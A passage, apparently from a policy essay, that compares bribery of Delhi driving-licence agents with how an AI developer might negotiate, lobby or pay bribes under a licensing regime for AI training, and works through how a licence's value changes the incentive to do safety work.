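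Prices would probably be set differently too. Delhi's agents quoted nearly everyone with the right documents between Rs1,000 and Rs1,700, and the men in a hurry paid about the same as the rest. A large AI developer would negotiate individually, as Nvidia did with the President over its chip sales, so its payment could reflect how much it stood to lose. It would also have lawful ways to gain influence that a driving licence applicant lacks, including lobbyists, campaign contributions and jobs for former officials. Displacement is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for training licences than it was for driving licences in Delhi.

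One worry, that the developer will choose only the cheapest measure, does shrink as the licence becomes more valuable. Suppose the licence in the example is worth $10 billion instead of $100 million, while the costs stay the same. Each percentage point added to the chance of approval is then worth $100 million, more than three times the cost of the safety work, so any measure that adds even one point pays for itself. The developer would do the safety work if the regulator rewarded it, but it would also lobby, and it would make the payment too if it thought nobody would find out.
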